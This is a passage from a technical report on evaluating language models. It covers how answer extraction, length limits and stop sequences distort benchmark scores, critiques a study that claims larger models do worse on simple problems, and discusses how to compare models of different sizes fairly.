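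Instruction tuning reduces the gain from CoT-decoding because it makes the model more likely to start its answer with reasoning. CoT-decoding raised the GSM8K accuracy of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B by 7 points, from 31.2% to 38.2%, compared with 15 points for the base model.

The instruction-tuned models that Ariel and colleagues tested reasoned about as often with greedy decoding as with ordinary sampling. The team reran five models, one from each family, on MATH-500 at temperature 0.7. In the pooled results, *w* didn't change, the gain over the requested baseline fell by 0.2 points, and the gain over the forced baseline fell by 0.7 points. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary sampling seldom changes how a reply begins. An evaluator who suspects that a bare prompt keeps a model from reasoning will therefore learn more by changing the prompt than by raising the temperature to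 0.7.

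## How do answer extraction and length limits turn right answers into wrong ones?

A bare prompt doesn't tell the model how to write its answer, so the evaluator has to guess the format when writing the extraction rule. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if that guess is wrong or if the reply reaches the length limit before giving the answer.

Answers are easier to extract when the prompt specifies where to put them. The GSM8K prompt in Inspect Evals tells the model to put its answer on its own line at the end, after "ANSWER:", so the program can search for that marker. After a bare "Answer:", the model might reasonably write a single number, a sentence or a page of working.

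### Three correct replies under three rules

In the few-shot example near the start of the report, Ann buys 3 bags of 4 apples, for a total of 12 apples. The table shows three invented replies to that problem, all correct. The strict rule accepts only a number after "####". Of the other two rules, one takes the last number in the reply and the other takes the first.

| Reply | Strict | Last number | First number |
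| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `12` | Nothing found, wrong | 12, right | 12, right |
| `12 apples, because 3 bags hold 4 apples each.` | Nothing found, wrong | 4, wrong | 12, right |
| `3 bags of 4 apples make 12 apples. #### 12` | 12, right | 12, right | 3, wrong |

The model was right every time, but its measured accuracy is 33% under the strict rule and 67% under each of the others. The last-number rule marks a correct answer wrong when the model explains it afterwards, and the first-number rule does so when the model shows its working first. A first-number rule would therefore lower measured accuracy the most for models that reason without being asked.

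A bare prompt doesn't mention "####", so a model is unlikely to write it unless its training text included solutions in GSM8K's style. The strict score therefore partly measures familiarity with the benchmark. XTuner still scores answers this way by default.

Small details of an extraction rule can also make a right answer count as wrong. One example on the LM Evaluation Harness's *Filters* page matches "The answer is" followed by any run of digits, periods and commas. From "The answer is 12." it extracts "12." with the period, which doesn't exactly match "12". Another example on the page avoids this by requiring the match to end in a digit.

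Lenient rules can give points for answers that shouldn't count as right. If the correct answer is 12, the last-number rule would give a point for "It is either 7 or 12." In the earlier formula for measured accuracy, a strict rule lowers *s*, the chance of a point when the model knows the answer, and a lenient rule raises *g*, the chance of a point when it doesn't.

### A large model that left out the box

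Ariel and colleagues scored the replies in their baseline study both ways. Their prompts asked for the final answer inside a box, written `\boxed{}`. When they asked Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for the answer alone, it left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 GSM8K replies and usually wrote just the number. Strict scoring could not read these replies, but content scoring could:

| | Strict | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
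| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 11.4% | 40.2% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| Gap | −12.3 | +16.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 11.5% | 46.3% |
| MATH-500, Ministral 3 8B | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Gap | −22.1 | +12.7 |

The strict scores alone could look like inverse scaling, because a model with 8.9 billion parameters beats one with 125 billion on both benchmarks. But the larger model could write the box, since with chain-of-thought it scored 96.8% on GSM8K under strict scoring and 97.0% under content scoring. Its chain-of-thought gain over the requested baseline was 85.4 points under strict scoring and 56.8 under content scoring. The strict gain is larger because it includes the benefit of writing the box.

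This is an extreme case. Across the main panel, content scoring raised requested accuracy by an average of only 1.8 points on GSM8K, but by 20.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. Five solved examples increased the share of BIG-Bench Hard replies in the required format from 56% to 99%. They raised strict accuracy by 21.7 points but content accuracy by only 1.4, so most of their apparent benefit came from teaching the format.

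To check whether content scoring was too generous, three of the authors judged a sample of outputs without seeing either score. The sample included 215 GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard outputs that strict scoring had marked wrong and content scoring had marked correct. They judged 98.1% of these 215 outputs correct.

For part of the sample, that figure replaces one author's verdicts with another's. With the original verdicts, it is 95.3%. The replaced rater had also accepted 12 of 27 outputs that both scoring methods marked wrong, while the other two raters accepted 1 of 23 and none of 26. Under either figure, content scoring rarely gave a point for a wrong answer when it overruled strict scoring.

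Extraction rules this accurate take work to write. The GSM8K rules convert `\frac{30}{2}` to 15 and "2:00 pm" to 2. The rules also skip a box that contains only the placeholder from the instructions. On HotpotQA, 5.5% of requested replies included a copied placeholder. It usually came after the real answer, and in those cases a rule that took the last box would have missed the answer.

### Replies that reach the length limit

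A reply that reaches the length limit partway through a solution has no final answer to extract. A strict extraction rule returns nothing, and a last-number rule returns the last number in the unfinished solution, such as the 45 zebras in the yacht problem.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 replies from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from 2024, to each of 1,023 MATH problems. Raising the length limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of cut-off replies from 9.6% to 3.2%.

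However, the longer limit seems to have turned few wrong answers into right ones on the hardest problems. Chakma and colleagues listed the problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. The list changed no more when they raised the limit than when they repeated the test with the same limit. The number of cut-off replies therefore doesn't show how many more answers would have been right without the limit.

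The cost can be much larger for models that write long reasoning. Ariel and colleagues also ran eight models with their built-in reasoning modes on, using greedy decoding and a limit of 30,720 tokens. They counted replies cut off at the limit as wrong. These are the GSM8K results for four of the models, next to their accuracy with ordinary chain-of-thought and the mode off:

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Reasoning mode | Reasoning replies cut off |
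| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 91.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.4% | 74.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 96.3% | 55.3% | 42.2% |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 41 points lower in reasoning mode, which is close to the share of its replies that the length limit cut off. It trailed the much smaller Qwen3-8B by 37 points in this mode but led it by 2 with ordinary chain-of-thought. Some of the cut-off replies may have been loops, which greedy decoding makes more likely and a higher limit would not have fixed.

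A tighter limit would have lowered the scores much further on harder problems. When Ariel and colleagues cut the same reasoning off at 3,072 tokens, the average accuracy of the eight models on MATH-500 fell from 85.5% to 51.7%. On GSM8K, whose problems need less reasoning, it fell only from 84.6% to 79.9%.

A length limit can also make training look more effective than it was. Fan trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When Fan made the models answer at the limit instead of counting unfinished replies as wrong, the trained model's scores differed from the original's by only −0.9 to +1.5 points. The training had mostly taught the model to answer before the limit. That helps anyone who runs it with the same limit, but the original gain is weak evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

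Without any training, forcing an answer also raised the original model's accuracy on 300 MATH problems from 73.3% to 80.2% at temperature 0.6. Of the model's incorrect greedy replies that reached the length limit, 54.8% became correct when Fan forced an answer at some point in the reply. An evaluator wouldn't know the best point in advance, so a fixed stopping rule would probably recover fewer correct answers.

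### Running on past the answer

After answering a bare prompt, a base model may go on to invent another question, as mentioned earlier, because the prompt looks like part of a list of exercises. Given the apple problem, it might produce this:

```
12

Question: Ben has 5 pens and buys 2 more. How many pens?
Answer: 7
```

The answer to the original question is right, but a last-number rule extracts 7. XTuner's strict rule can fail on such a reply too, because it searches only the last 300 characters and would miss "#### 12" if the model followed it with a few invented questions.

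Evaluators prevent this with stop sequences, such as "Question:" or a blank line, which end generation. The LM Evaluation Harness puts a blank line between solved examples by default, according to EleutherAI, so a base model that follows the pattern will write a blank line after its answer. Instruction-tuned models depend less on stop sequences because they have learned to end their replies.

A stop sequence can also cut off a good reply if the string appears in the working. In 2024, a user of Hugging Face's leaderboard pointed out that its GSM8K test stopped at any colon. A reply that began "Here is the calculation:" would have ended there and scored zero.

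Hugging Face's staff replied that the setting came from the original GSM8K code in EleutherAI's harness, which had since changed. They had kept it so that anyone could reproduce their results, and they lacked the compute to rerun more than 6,000 models. The rule applied to every model, but it did the most harm to those that used colons in their working.

Using the wrong quotation marks can disable a stop sequence. The LM Evaluation Harness's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that `'\n'` in single quotes means a backslash and the letter n, while `"\n"` in double quotes means a line break. With single quotes, the program looks for two characters that the model will probably never write, so generation continues past the answer.

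### What the harness does by default

The defaults in the LM Evaluation Harness leave most of these choices to whoever writes the task:

| Setting | Default |
| --- | --- |
| Type of output | Generated text |
| Solved examples | None |
| Output limit and stop sequences | None set in the task |
| Answer extraction | None |
| Score for generated text | Exact match |

According to the harness's *scoring and metrics* page, the program scores the raw output if the task defines no extraction rule. With a bare prompt, "12" would then get a point, while "12 apples" and "12." would not. Tasks can replace these defaults, so they matter most to evaluators who write their own tasks and leave the settings blank.

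According to the harness's *custom model* page, generation runs until a stop sequence or the maximum length. If the task sets no maximum, the limit depends on the software that runs the model, and it can be very short. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library, when used directly, decodes greedily and stops after 20 tokens unless the user or the model's settings specify otherwise. That is enough for a bare number but would cut off the 84-token reply from the baseline study.

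*Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* advises users who see unexpected scores to check whether the extraction rule fits the model's output. This catches large failures, but users may not notice a score that is 5 points too low. The harness can score the same outputs under several extraction rules, so users can compare a strict rule with a lenient one without running the model again.

### How far a size gap can move

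Suppose the extraction rule can't read 10% of a large model's correct answers and 2% of a small model's. If *L* and *S* are the accuracies they would have with perfect extraction, the measured gap is

$$0.90L - 0.98S$$

Suppose an extraction rule misses 10% of a large model's right answers and 2% of a small model's, and never gives a point for a wrong answer. If the true accuracies are 80% and 60%, the measured ones are 72% and 58.8%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13.2. If the true accuracies are 63% and 60%, the measured ones are 56.7% and 58.8%, and the small model appears to lead by 2.1 points. The large model scores lower whenever its true accuracy is less than about 1.09 times the small model's.

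The gap widens if the small model has the higher failure rate. If 2% of the large model's answers and 10% of the small model's are unreadable, the 20-point gap becomes 24.4 points.

Both large and small models give unreadable answers. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B left out the box in 81% of its requested GSM8K replies. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model from 2024, left it out in 38% of its replies when Fan sampled answers to MATH problems at temperature 1. These replies made up about half of Llama's failures, though some would have been wrong in any format.

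However, many failures are real errors. Fan checked how often a reply marked wrong contained a correct boxed answer earlier in the text. At most 0.4% of wrong replies from the older Qwen models without built-in reasoning did, compared with 1.5% to 2.2% of those from Qwen3. Accepting an earlier correct box would therefore have changed these models' scores very little.

### The case for strict scoring

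Strict extraction rules can be defended, like letter scoring earlier, on the grounds that answering in the required format is a useful skill. According to a comment in the GSM8K scoring code of Oumi, a toolkit for training language models, the strict rule "also tests the formatting of the model".

The argument works only if the prompt specified the format. Ariel and colleagues asked for a boxed answer, so Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's low strict score reflects a real failure to follow instructions. A bare GSM8K prompt doesn't specify a format, so a model that leaves out "####" hasn't failed to follow instructions.

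Even when the prompt specifies the format, a strict score depends on both following the format and solving the problem, and users can improve the first more easily. Five solved examples brought nearly all BIG-Bench Hard replies into the required format but barely raised the share of correct answers. The 11.4% figure is useful to a team that will use the same kind of prompt with a program that reads only boxes, but it is weak evidence that the model is worse at arithmetic than one with 8.9 billion parameters.

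## Do larger models really do worse on some simple problems?

Larger models do score lower than smaller ones on some kinds of question, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Hakim (2026) reported it for 7.7% of problems sampled from five common text benchmarks, and concluded that large models fail these problems because they write too much. The evidence for that explanation is weak. Hakim chose the problems because large models had failed them, then tested the explanation with a prompt that changed more than the length of the replies.

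### What Hakim did

Hakim gave 1,485 problems to 31 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA, MMLU-STEM (the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU) and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The models used greedy decoding and could write at most 512 tokens.

Hakim then compared small models (up to 10 billion parameters) with large ones (70 billion or more) on each problem, leaving out problems that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong. A problem counted as inverse if the small models' average accuracy was more than 5 points higher than the large models'. This was true of 115 problems (7.7%), on which the small models led by 28.4 points. The large models led by more than 5 points on 48.1% of the problems.

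A second experiment used only the 115 inverse problems. Seven models answered each of them under three prompts, for a total of 2,415 replies:

| | Control | Brief | Direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | "Problem:", the problem, "Solution:" | Adds a limit of 50 words and asks for essential steps only | Asks for the number only |
| BoolQ | Asks for careful thought, then only Yes or No | Asks for Yes or No and a reason, in ten words or less | Asks for Yes or No only |
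| The other three | "Question:", the question, "Answer:" | Asks for the letter and one sentence of explanation | Asks for the letter only |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points. The small models' scores below follow from the reported gaps:

| | Large models | Small models | Small models' lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 40.2% | 84.4% | 44.2 |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 14.8 |

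The large models' median reply shrank from 197 tokens to 78, while the small models' replies became only 15% shorter. The large models overtook the small ones on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, by 7.7 points on one and 15.9 on the other.

Hakim argues that large models overthink easy problems, elaborating until they make a mistake, and that limiting response length prevents this. Some reasoning still helps, since the large models scored lower with the direct prompt (61.7%) than with the brief one. Hakim suggests that overthinking comes from training on human ratings, because raters tend to reward long answers and larger models may learn this preference more fully.

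Hakim also read 100 failed replies from large models and classified 41% to 82% of them, depending on the benchmark, as long and wrong. But a long reply with an error fits this category whether or not the length caused the error.

Reply lengths give the explanation little support. BoolQ was the only dataset where replies to inverse problems were significantly longer than replies to problems where large models led (121 tokens against 104). On GSM8K, where the brief prompt reversed the gap, replies to inverse problems were about 9 tokens shorter.

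### How selecting failures makes a new prompt look like a cure

Whether a model solves a problem often depends on small details of the wording, so some of a large model's failures under one prompt wouldn't happen under another. Hakim collected problems that large models had failed, and so included many of these accidental failures.

Greedy decoding hides this because rerunning the same prompt reproduces nearly all the same failures, which makes them look like a lasting weakness. A new prompt causes new accidental failures, but they are spread across all the problems, not just the selected ones. Accuracy on the selected problems therefore rises whatever the new prompt says, an effect called regression to the mean.

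A simple case shows how large it can be. Suppose that 19 small and 4 large models each have a 0.8 chance of solving any problem under a given prompt, so size makes no difference. Suppose also that their successes are independent of each other and from prompt to prompt, and that repeating a prompt always gives the same answer. If *a* of the small models and *b* of the large ones are right, the problem counts as inverse when

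$$\frac{a}{19}-\frac{b}{4}>0.05$$

The probability of this is the sum over the possible values of *b*:

| Large models right | Probability | Small models that must be right | Probability | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.410 | Impossible | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 16 or more | 0.455 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 11 or more | 0.993 | 0.153 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 6 or more | 1.000 | 0.026 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 1 or more | 1.000 | 0.002 |

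About 37% of the problems would count as inverse by chance. Hakim excluded problems that at least 90% of the 31 models solve. Doing the same lowers the figure to 33%, assuming the eight mid-sized models also have a 0.8 chance of solving each problem.

Hakim's 7.7% is much lower, so this case can't describe the whole sample. Many of the problems were probably easy for almost every model, and large models are usually better. But chance still produces inverse problems when large models are better on every problem. The second column below gives them a 0.9 chance and the small models 0.7:

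| | All models 0.8 | Large 0.9, small 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems that count as inverse | 37% | 9% |
| Small models' average lead on them | 23 points | 18 points |
| Large models' accuracy on them, same prompt | 61% | 60% |
| Large models' accuracy on them, any new prompt | 80% | 90% |

Any new prompt would raise the large models' accuracy on the selected problems by 19 points in one of these cases and 30 in the other, without fixing anything. Hakim's brief prompt raised it by 26.3 points.

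This doesn't prove that chance explains the result. Real models share many of their mistakes, so their successes aren't independent, and the 28.4-point lead Hakim found is larger than the lead in either case. Some of the 115 problems may be real examples of inverse scaling, but the experiment can't distinguish them from problems where larger models did worse by chance.

The second experiment added another round of selection, because Hakim chose its large models partly for how strongly they showed the problem. This is why the small models led by 44.2 points there instead of 28.4. Hakim acknowledges that the reported two-thirds reduction of the gap is therefore an upper bound, and calls for a replication with all the large models.

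Several of the supporting statistics have the same weakness. Hakim reports that small models scored significantly higher than large ones on the inverse problems of every benchmark, and that accuracy on these problems fell as model size increased (a correlation of −0.39). Both results are almost inevitable because the problems were chosen for the fact that small models did better on them.

Hakim cautions that greedy decoding may make large models wordier than sampling would, and so overstate the effect. That is possible, but greedy decoding also preserves accidental failures, which seems more important here. Hakim adds that the study doesn't establish why large models would need to be told to be brief.

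Even if the whole improvement were real, a gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of the problems would add only 2.0 points to overall accuracy. If the brief prompt lowered large models' accuracy on the remaining problems by more than 2.2 points, their overall accuracy would fall. The second experiment didn't include those problems, so it can't show that ordinary prompts hide part of large models' overall ability.

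### The brief prompt also asked for a letter

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the brief prompt says that the question is multiple choice and asks for a letter, while the control prompt does neither. A model that correctly replies "mercury" to the control prompt is still marked wrong, because Hakim's scoring rules require an answer letter. The accuracy gain could therefore come from the request for a letter, the limit on length, or both.

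The effect on each benchmark fits this concern. These figures are the midpoints of Hakim's reported intervals:

| Benchmark | What the prompts say about the form of the answer | Effect of the brief prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | Both ask for Yes or No | 8 points |
| GSM8K | Neither specifies a form | 21 points |
| CommonsenseQA | Only the brief prompt asks for a letter | 34 points |
| MMLU-STEM | Only the brief prompt asks for a letter | 43 points |
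| ARC-Easy | Only the brief prompt asks for a letter | 53 points |

The effect was largest on the benchmarks where the brief prompt added a request for a letter. It was smallest on BoolQ, the only benchmark where replies to inverse problems were significantly longer. If long replies were the main cause of the errors, BoolQ should have improved more. But the request for a letter can't explain the gain on GSM8K. Selection and the scoring of numbers are more likely explanations there.

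One of Hakim's patterns for GSM8K looks for a number after "answer is", "=" or "equals". Suppose a model solves the yacht problem like this:

```
3 x 15 = 45 zebras. 20 + 15 + 45 = 80 animals.
The yacht needs 20 more sheep.
```

The reply is correct, but the first number after an equals sign is 45 and the last is 80, so this pattern extracts a wrong answer whether it takes the first match or the last. A reply with only calculation steps would more often end with "100 - 80 = 20", from which the pattern extracts the right answer if it takes the last match. The brief prompt is meant to produce this kind of reply, so it may make correct answers easier to extract.

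The letter rules have gaps too. The fallback rule matches only a separate A, B, C or D in the last sentence, so it misses E, the fifth option in CommonsenseQA. It could also read the first word of "A magnet attracts iron" as option A. The description of the rules is probably incomplete, because a letter followed by a sentence of explanation, the form the brief prompt requests, doesn't clearly fit any of the listed patterns. The size of the scoring error is therefore uncertain.

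Hakim checked 200 random replies by hand and found that the program had extracted the answer correctly from 98.5% of them. This suggests that extraction worked well on average, but it is weak evidence about the replies that matter here, which are those from the four largest models to inverse problems. If the sample came from the 46,035 replies in the main experiment, it would include only about two of these.

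An error rate of 1.5% would mean about 690 misread replies in the main experiment. The four largest models failed only about 230 times on the inverse problems, given the 49.5% accuracy Hakim reports for large models there. Misreading large models' replies also makes a problem more likely to count as inverse, so errors would be more common among these 230 failures than in a random sample of replies. The check therefore can't rule out that extraction errors caused many of these failures.

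### Which models count as large?

Hakim reports 10 small models and 11 large ones in the text, but the model list contains 19 small and 4 large by the stated size limits. It isn't clear which grouping produced the results. The risk of chance findings is high with either. For example, if every model had a 0.8 chance of answering each problem correctly, groups of 10 and 11 would make 43% of problems inverse, meaning that small models score higher than large ones.

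All four large models in the list belong to the Llama family, while the small ones come from eight or so developers. A problem that Llama models handle badly under this prompt could therefore count as inverse even if size had no effect. One of the four, Llama-3-70B-Base, is a base model and may have kept generating text after its answers, because Hakim set no stop sequence beyond each model's end-of-text token. At least three of the small models are base models too, but they make up a smaller share of their group.

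The second experiment used different large models. Two of the four models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-LLM-67B, are below the limit of 70 billion parameters, and a third, Llama-3.1-70B, isn't in the list of 31. Only Llama-3.1-405B is in the list and above the limit, and its accuracy rose from 41.5% to 67.2%, about as much as the group's average.

The two reversals that Hakim treats as proof of hidden ability in large models are based on very few problems. GSM8K had 13 inverse problems and MMLU-STEM had 11, so each problem counts for 7.7 points on GSM8K and 9.1 on MMLU-STEM. The smaller of the two reported leads is 7.7 points, the equivalent of one GSM8K problem.

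Some of the printed statistics also contradict each other. The five confidence intervals for differences in reply length are all exactly 20 tokens wide, but real intervals would vary because the benchmarks had different numbers of inverse problems. The MMLU-STEM interval, 18.8 to 38.8 tokens, excludes zero, but the *p*-value given for the same test is 0.056, which isn't significant. Hakim also gives the small models' lead on the inverse problems as 39.9 points in one place, but the lead calculated from the same accuracies is 29.4. The 39.9 comes from adding how much better small models did on inverse problems than on normal ones (10.7) to how much worse large models did (29.2).

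### A placebo prompt

A placebo would help to separate these explanations: a prompt that changes the wording as much as the brief prompt does, but asks for neither a short reply nor a particular form of answer. For example, it could tell the model that the question comes from a collection of exercises. Two further prompts would separate length from format on the multiple-choice problems. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the large models on the 115 problems, starting from 40.2%:

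| New prompt | Long replies cause errors | Selection | The missing letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Asks for a letter, with an explanation of any length | Little change | Rises | Rises |
| Asks for a short reply, but no letter | Rises | Rises | Little change |

If more than one explanation is partly right, the sizes of the gains would show how much each contributes. Hakim's direct prompt can't separate their contributions because it both shortens the reply and asks for a specific form of answer. It achieved 21.5 points of the brief prompt's 26.3-point gain, which all three explanations could account for.

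In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) used a placebo of this kind. They tested Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode on, under nine prompt conditions, one of which mentioned an irrelevant number. The test used 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with eight runs per question. They stopped the reasoning at a fixed point and took the option to which the model then assigned the highest probability.

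When output was cut off at 512 tokens, asking the model to be concise and answer early raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. This prompt also scored 2.3 to 3.4 points higher than prompts that stated a token limit, so the gain didn't come merely from adding an instruction. With a cutoff of 2,048 tokens, the gain was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero. Carlon and colleagues hadn't selected the questions based on the model's failures, and the benefit of brevity was far smaller than the 26 points in Hakim's experiment.

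Their results also show how a token limit can exaggerate that benefit. The share of runs that finished within 512 tokens and gave the right answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. An evaluator who counted every unfinished reply as wrong would have reported a gain of almost 14 points instead of 4. Hakim used the same limit, but half of the large models' control replies were at most 197 tokens long, so cut-off replies can explain only part of that result.

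### Brevity on the same five benchmarks

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It tested eight models with greedy decoding on 11,465 questions from the same five benchmarks. It compared a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences with one asking for a telegraphic style, without articles, prepositions or conjunctions. Both prompts asked for a last line with "Answer:" followed by the answer.

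On GSM8K, the telegraphic style changed the accuracy of four commercial models by between −0.6 points (GPT-5.4) and +4.1 points (GPT-4o). The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, fell by 10.1 points. Brevity therefore favored the stronger models, but mostly by harming the small one. In Hakim's experiment, the small models lost only about 3 points, and nearly all of the change came from the large models' gains. However, telegraphic style is a more unusual request than a word limit, and developers don't disclose the sizes of the commercial models.

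On MMLU-STEM some models seemed to improve a great deal, but Adeyemi and colleagues traced much of this to answer extraction:

| Model | Rise in accuracy | Rise in share of replies with a readable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 35.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.7 | 14.1 |

The program could find an answer in only 49% of Gemma's full-sentence replies, against 88% of its telegraphic ones. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore don't count accuracy gains like Gemma's as better reasoning. GPT-5.4, which already scored 93.0% in full sentences, gained 0.2 points with telegraphic replies. Failed answer extraction is thus a plausible cause of Hakim's large effect on the same benchmark, though the two studies used different prompts and scoring rules.

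### Inverse scaling in other studies

Earlier research also found that inverse scaling can depend on the prompt. In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues published a collection of text tasks on which larger models did worse, for instance because an easier task distracted them or because they relied on strong prior expectations instead of the prompt. Wei and colleagues (2023) then tested a wider range of models and found that on many of the tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again for the largest models. Adding one solved example or asking for chain-of-thought reduced some of the failures. These remedies lengthened the prompt or the reply, whereas Hakim's shortened the reply.

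Overthinking is a plausible explanation because longer reasoning can lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which reasoning models did worse when they reasoned for longer, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted by these details, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted them but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. However, the researchers designed the tasks to produce this effect, and they varied reasoning length rather than model size. Their results show that overthinking occurs, but not that it explains why large models failed Hakim's 115 problems.

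Finding individual problems on which larger models do worse requires correcting for chance. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) developed a way to do this for BERT, an early language model. In a direct comparison, the largest version of BERT appeared worse than the next largest on 4.5% of the questions in a test of logical inference. But two copies of the smaller version that differed only in the random seed of their final training gave different predictions on about 8%.

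To deal with this noise, they pretrained ten models of each size and gave each of them five separate rounds of final training. They counted the questions on which the larger size was worse by at least some margin *t*, then repeated the count for two groups that each contained half of the small models and half of the large ones. Any difference between the mixed groups is due to chance, so

$$\text{share truly worse} \;\geq\; \text{share found by size} - \text{share found in mixed groups}$$

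on average. By this measure, the largest of their models was worse than the smallest on at least 4% of the questions, while its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Zhong and colleagues thus found that larger models can be worse on particular questions, but on fewer than a direct comparison suggests.

Hakim's data would allow a similar check without new model runs. One could randomly divide the 23 small and large models into groups of 19 and 4, count the problems that pass the 5-point threshold, and repeat this many times. If the random groups produced about as many inverse problems as the real ones, the 115 inverse problems would be poor evidence that size matters.

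Comparing question types instead of single problems also reduces the role of chance. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) did this for 19 open models that take images and text, using greedy decoding and prompts that asked for an option letter or a concise answer. It compared larger and smaller models only within the same family. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model had a net lead of at least five questions on a question type with 20 or more questions.

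They, too, selected the cases from the same data they used to test them, so they call their *p*-values exploratory. Only 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant, even before any correction. Many of the others could be accidents, since a lead of five questions is easy to get by chance.

In one of the strongest cases, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat the 32-billion one by 22 points on 150 jigsaw questions. The smaller model got 44 questions right that the larger one missed, and the larger one got 11 right that the smaller one missed. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven in the smaller model's favor would occur in about 4 of every million comparisons. The smaller model still led when Saxena and colleagues reordered the answer options.

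In another family, Molmo 2, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.3% on the same questions and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.7%. So larger models can do worse on a whole type of question, at least when they answer directly. The lower score here isn't due to the prompt lacking an instruction to answer with a letter.

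## How should models of different sizes be compared?

The right settings depend on what the comparison is for. An evaluator can run every model under one fixed setting, use the setting each developer recommends, or search for each model's best setting with the same budget.

| Policy | Question it answers | Who favors it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed setting | Which model does better with exactly this input? | Public leaderboards | The setting may suit one size better |
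| Developer's recommended setting | Which model does better when users follow the documentation? | Developers, and evaluators who follow their advice | Some developers tune their advice more carefully than others |
| Best setting found | Which model does better after tuning? | Companies choosing a model for a product, safety evaluators | The search may work better for one model or overfit the test |

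Under any of these policies, all replies need to be scored by the same criteria. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends this for every comparison. It lets the prompt and decoding settings depend on the goal, because testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it shows little about what the model could do with a better one.

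According to *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), Stanford's HELM suite uses simple fixed prompts because its developers wanted models to work without "model-specific incantations". A fixed setting also suits a company that has one prompt and can't change it. Recommended settings are closer to how careful users run a model, but they often don't specify the prompt's wording.

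An equal search budget could mean equal computation or an equal number of prompts. A 70B model takes about 23 times as much computation per token as a 3B model, so equal computation would allow about 23 times as many trials on the smaller model. Trying the same number of prompts on both is easier to defend. OLMES, described earlier, does this on a very small scale, trying two question forms per model.

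### Tuning the prompt for each model

Aali and colleagues compared HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives, using six models, seven benchmarks and temperature 0. When they gave each model its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. These are the MMLU-Pro results for the two open models, on 1,000 questions:

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
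| HELM's standard prompt | 64.7% | 44.9% | 19.8 |
| Same instruction in a structured layout | 62.7% | 41.7% | 21.0 |
| Structured layout, asks for step-by-step reasoning | 68.5% | 66.2% | 2.3 |
| Adds solved examples chosen by random search | 68.5% | 68.6% | −0.1 |
| Adds instructions and examples chosen by an optimizer, MIPROv2 | 56.5% | 68.6% | −12.1 |

Asking for reasoning closed nearly all of the gap, and an evaluator could have found this by trying one extra prompt, without a search. The last row shows that equal search budgets can still understate one model's accuracy. The same optimizer ran on both models, but Llama scored 12 points lower than it did with the plain request for reasoning. The search had 35 questions to learn from and 35 for choosing between prompts, while MIPROv2 normally needs at least 200. Aali and colleagues also ran each search only once.

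In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in rank. They tuned prompts for five anonymous models from 2024, including two open ones with 8 and 123 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the models' order with default prompts and their order with tuned prompts averaged 0.23 over eight datasets, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. On GSM8K, the 8B model came first after tuning, ahead of the 123B model and the three closed ones. They didn't repeat the prompt searches, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

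Prompt tuning can also change the ranking of newer models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested eight models on 559 chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 before tuning and above both after it. No prompt optimizer worked best for every model.

However, changes in rank can exaggerate the effect of a prompt. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, tested 15 models with three prompts. A model's overall score typically changed by only about 14% of the difference between the best and worst models' scores, yet some models moved by as many as seven places because the scores in the middle were close together. The difference in points between models, reported with its uncertainty, is therefore more informative than their ranks.

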